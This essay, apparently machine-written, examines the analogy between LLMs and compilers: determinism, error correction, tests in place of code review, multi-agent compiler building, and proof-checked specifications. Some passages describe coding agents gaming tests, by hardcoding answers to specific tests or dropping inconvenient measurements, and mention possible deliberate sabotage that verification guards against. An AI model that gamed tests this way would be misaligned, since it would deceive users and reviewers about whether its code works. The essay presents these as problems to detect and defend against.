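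Determinism is still useful because it lets developers reproduce a fault or confirm that a generated file came from its description. But it guarantees the same output only when the input and the tool are unchanged. tianpan.co's *LLM-as-Compiler Is a Metaphor Your Codebase Can't Survive* points out that moving one instruction within a prompt or updating the model can change the code. A new version of a compiler may also produce different machine instructions, but its developers intend them to have the same meaning.

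This matters less if the shop keeps the Python program that the model wrote and reruns it, because it can then apply the same rules every month. If the shop sends the prompt again each month instead, it may keep the oldest record for each customer in January and the newest in February.

Variation can also help with checking. The shop could ask for the program three times and run all three versions on the same list. If the results differ, either the request was ambiguous or at least one version is wrong. Even if they agree, all three may contain the same mistake.

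### Whether the model errs less than its user

Philip Su, an engineer who has worked at Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, has argued for "lights-out" codebases, in which no person sees or edits the code. The term comes from data centres that run without staff. In Scrum Master Toolbox Podcast's *AI-Assisted Coding*, Su compares coding models to the chess program Stockfish, which beats the best human players. Nobody would ask a chess master to check each of Stockfish's moves for errors, and Su expects human changes to code to look as risky one day as overriding those moves. Su is describing where programming is heading and does not yet recommend the practice. In Molochinations' *Molochinating One Year On* (2026), Su wrote that recent developments had strengthened these convictions.

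The chess comparison works well for tasks that have a score. The rules of chess determine who has won, so anyone can run an engine through a thousand games and count its wins. Making a program faster without changing its results is a similar task. But when a model removes duplicate customers, no one can count how often it is right until someone has decided which customers are duplicates.

Making fewer mistakes than a programmer would not be enough for an AI model to be trusted as compilers are, because teams reviewed programmers' work too. Compilers meet a much higher standard. In Marcozzi and colleagues' tests, compiler bugs so rarely made real programs fail that programmers can reasonably suspect the source code first. Programmers could trust an AI model in the same way if unwanted results nearly always came from mistakes in the request.

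In a late 2025 post, Trail of Bits wrote that models were "not even close" to making fewer errors than people. The post describes how Vendetect, a tool for finding copied code, crashed on a developer's computer. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself, which can exhaust a program's memory in Python, and rewrote the function. The crashes stopped, but the tool no longer found anything. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in a capital letter, which Macs normally treat as the same name.

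Models have improved so much since then that the general verdict may no longer hold. In the Vendetect case, the reviewer found Claude's explanation plausible and discovered the mistake by running the tool and its tests, so the case is not a clear argument for reading code.

Su also argues, more practically, that developers who produce 5 to 20 times as much code have no time to review it all. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, goes further, arguing that human review of agents' code gives no real assurance because people approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. He proposes that an independent agent review most changes. People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

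These are good reasons to doubt that people can keep reading everything, but they are not evidence that the unread code is correct. Monperrus offers no new experiment. The whole scheme depends on whether different agents fail on the same code, which Monperrus lists as a topic for future research.

### Whether a correction lasts

Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, accepts that all major compilers have bugs. For Eline, the important difference is that compiler developers can find the faulty lines, correct them, and add a test that fails if the fault returns. An AI model's behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers produced by training. Researchers can't yet identify which of them caused a particular mistake, or adjust them to remove it.

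A developer can train a model further on examples of a mistake, which may make the mistake rarer. But it may come back when somebody words the request differently, and testing a few requests cannot rule that out.

Bug reports also protect users of a model less than users of a compiler. If a million shops ask a model for a program to remove duplicate customer records, they will get many different programs. A shop that discovers customers are missing from its records can correct its own program, but that doesn't fix the other shops' programs.

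The situation is better when many people share one AI-written program. That program is ordinary software, whose faults developers can find, correct and test for. If the million shops all installed the same AI-written program for removing duplicates, one bug report could help them all.

### What people keep

Programmers routinely delete object code and recompile, because everything they decided is in the source. Someone who deletes AI-written code and sends the original prompt again may lose decisions that the prompt doesn't contain. Suppose the shop noticed the 39 missing customers and had the program corrected. The original prompt still does not mention customers without an address, so a new program may drop them again.

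tianpan.co therefore compares a prompt to a memo. The code is what runs, what the tests exercise and what an engineer has to read when something fails at night. If the team treats it as disposable compiler output, after a few months nobody may be able to explain why a function works as it does.

This matters less for code that really is disposable. In the IT Revolution talk *What Handcrafted Servers Taught Us About Handcrafted Code*, the engineer Charity Majors distinguishes disposable code, which nobody tries to maintain, from durable code. If the shop deletes its program after cleaning one mailing list, it only has to check the list. Majors first drew this distinction in a post nine months before the talk, by which time she thought half of the post was out of date.

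A team could also keep its prompts and add every later correction to them. The prompts would then form a growing specification, and the team could regenerate the code from them as long as a separate check confirmed that each new version still met the specification.

### Tests in place of reading

The best-known attempt to replace reading code with testing it produced a compiler. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler of 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites.

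Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The tests had to be "nearly perfect", or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, the agents often broke old features as they added new ones, so Carlini set up automatic tests that every change had to pass.

The Linux kernel caused a different difficulty. All 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's corrections. Carlini's solution was to use GCC as a reference:

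1. Compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler.
2. If the kernel works, look for the fault in other files.
3. If it fails, compile more of the selected files with GCC until only the files that cause the failure remain.

Different agents could then work on bugs in different files. The method depends on a trusted program that already does the same job and on test suites that people built up over decades, but a shop that wants a new kind of booking system has neither of these.

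Even with these advantages, the tests missed serious errors. According to Regehr (2026), whose research group developed Csmith, the new compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs from Csmith in an early check, and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, another tool by the same group. Regehr then ran YARPGen repeatedly, cut each failing program down to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's Codex to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 tests with each tool revealed no more wrong code.

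With no failures in 200,000 tests, we can be 95 percent confident that the compiler mistranslates fewer than one in about 67,000 programs of that kind. This is a remarkable improvement, and Regehr achieved it without trying to understand the compiler's code. But the tests cover only the parts of C that the two tools generate. Regehr expected more bugs elsewhere, and did not know whether Codex's corrections were good beyond seeming to work.

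A test will also miss an error if it rests on the same assumption as the code, as *Verifying AI-Written Code with Independent Checks* (2026) warns. Suppose a model writes code to remove duplicate customer records for a shop, and assumes that people with the same email address are the same customer. It then writes a test in which two records share an address and one should remain. The test passes, even if the shop has many married couples who share an address. Somebody who knows the shop has to read the expected results, though these could be as short as a table of ten invented customers with a yes or no beside each.

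Agents may also try to pass the tests without doing the task. *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026) lists tricks that include leaving out inconvenient measurements and writing the answers to specific tests into the program. Tech Lead Journal's *Creator of Meta's Hack*, an interview with Julien Verlaguet, carries the heading "Your AI Will Always Cheat". Verlaguet created the programming language Hack and founded SkipLabs, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it makes a coding agent called Skipper.

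One defence is to combine checks that rule out opposite errors. For the customer list, the first check could require that no two remaining records share an address, and the second that every address in the old list appear in the new one. A program could pass the first by deleting every record, or the second by doing nothing, but to pass both it has to do at least some of the intended work.

Willison (2026) thinks that looking over every line was never the most effective way to validate a change. That is probably true of errors that show up in results, but it is less true of a program's structure. Regehr knows of no good automatic check for poor structure or needless complexity, and thinks that automatic tests can miss security flaws such as the misuse of an encryption library. Somebody still has to look at the code, or at least at its overall design, to catch these problems.

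The Thoughtworks post suggests deciding how much code to read by considering how likely an error is, how much harm it could do, and how likely somebody is to notice it. If the shop's program only prints address labels, an error means some customers miss a letter. If it permanently deletes records, the shop may discover the error too late to recover them. The post favors continuing to read at least the tests. *Agentic Code Quality* (2026) describes a similar approach of still reading some code but choosing carefully where automatic limits can do the checking.

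Stannard has gone further than most, but only for a program that suits this kind of checking. The program is easy to test on thousands of examples, and when a command is too complicated to analyse, it safely reports this instead of guessing. Stannard still reads the guide for programmers who use the software, and checks whether the software asks for approval of commands it should have recognised. Both tasks can be done without reading the code, but only by somebody who knows what the software is for.

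### Specifications and proofs

The shop could also write a more detailed request that answers every question in the table. The owner could check this page of English without knowing Python. But the model may still misread it, so somebody has to test the code or compare it with the page. The Thoughtworks post suggests that an input strict enough to make a model predictable might no longer be ordinary language. This is similar to Parnas's point that a description for a generator is itself a program.

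Trail of Bits thinks that before people can stop reviewing code, they will need better ways to record assumptions, such as that Vendetect's function would never call itself more than a few times. It also wants models to assemble software from parts that experts have already checked, such as a standard login module.

A proof can show that code follows a formal specification. In *Djinnlang*, Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) built a language in which people write only specifications. To specify the largest number in a list, for example, a user writes that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. An ordinary program turns the specification into statements for the proof tool Dafny, an AI model writes the code and the proofs, and Dafny checks them. The system also makes sure that the model has not altered the statements or used commands that skip a proof.

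The most original part is a rule against ambiguity. Write pre(x) for "x is a valid input" and q(x, o) for "output o meets the specification for input x". The model has to prove that

pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⟹ o₁ = o₂

This means that no input can have two different acceptable outputs. The model must also prove that every valid input has at least one.

Suppose the shop's specification consists of the two earlier checks on addresses. If a customer has an old record and a new one, a list with either record would pass. The model therefore could not prove the rule, and the system would reject the specification until somebody specified which record to keep and how to order the customers. The model could then no longer choose who stays on the list, so the comparison with compilers would hold much better.

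But a specification can be unambiguous and still wrong. If it treats a blank address like any other, it allows exactly one result for every list, and that result leaves out the 39 customers. Henniger and colleagues recommend repeating requirements in different words to expose such mistakes. If the shop added that all customers without an address must stay, the specification would contradict itself and the system would reject it. The repetition exposes the mistake only if somebody thinks of those customers.

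A person therefore still has to read the specification, which may not be much shorter than the code. The researchers gave two AI models specifications for three programs. Both models proved everything they needed to, and produced these numbers of lines of code, not counting the proofs:

| Program | Specification | Claude Fable 5.1, first version | Claude Fable 5.1, optimised | GPT 6 Astra, first version | GPT 6 Astra, optimised |
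|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 303 | 448 | 76 | 197 |
| File compressor | 81 | 448 | 545 | 72 | 210 |
| Interpreter for a small language | 166 | 257 | 1,440 | 187 | 359 |
| Total | 317 | 1,008 | 2,433 | 335 | 766 |

The specifications save almost no reading compared with GPT 6 Astra's first versions of the code, and the compressor's specification is longer than its code. They save much more compared with optimised code, which is also harder to follow. The specification for the system's own translator is nearly as long as its code (4,088 lines against 4,715), partly because its designers deliberately repeated themselves, but writing it that way exposed four bugs in the draft.

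The rule does not cover speed. On hard Sudoku puzzles, Claude's optimised program took 0.13 seconds and GPT 6 Astra's took 47.8 seconds, although both programs had proofs. Claude took about 21 hours to write and optimise the three programs, at a list price of about $1,026, while GPT 6 Astra took 33 minutes and cost about $47. The language cannot yet describe programs that do several things at once with shared data, and it cannot yet limit how long a program may run. Users also have to trust Dafny, the translator and the code that connects the program to the outside world.

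### Whether better models would make the differences immaterial

Su and others reply that models are improving so quickly that today's weaknesses are a poor guide to what later models will be able to do. Carlini's project supports this argument. Claude Opus 4.5 could write a C compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile large real programs, and its successor wrote one that could compile Linux. Since then, an agent has written a complete verified compiler under human supervision.

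Better models will make fewer mistakes, which would weaken the objections about error rates and the lack of lasting corrections. If a model almost never translates a clear request wrongly, it matters little that nobody can repair the rare fault inside it. Better models could also make it practical to keep specifications and regenerate the code from them. Providers can remove much of the unpredictability in models' output by changing their servers.

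But a model can't work out from the prompt alone whether two people who share an email address are one customer. A better model might find from past orders that they bought different things, or ask the owner. This could save the shop from a mistake, but the owner would still have to answer the question or accept the model's guess. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, makes the related point in a review of Carlini's compiler that design and stewardship matter more as AI automates the writing of code (cited in Willison, 2026).

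Even a more capable model may not be trying to do what its user wants. Henniger and colleagues give both deliberate sabotage and ordinary mistakes as reasons for their checks. A proof guards against both in the program's results, because Dafny rejects a wrong program whatever caused the error.

Mark Seemann, on the programming blog blog.ploeh.dk, considers a future in which people no longer read code. Models might then use languages that suit them better than Python or C, and long or repetitive code might no longer be a problem. But the models might also run into difficulties of their own, in programs that no person could understand well enough to repair. Seemann does not claim to know which is more likely.
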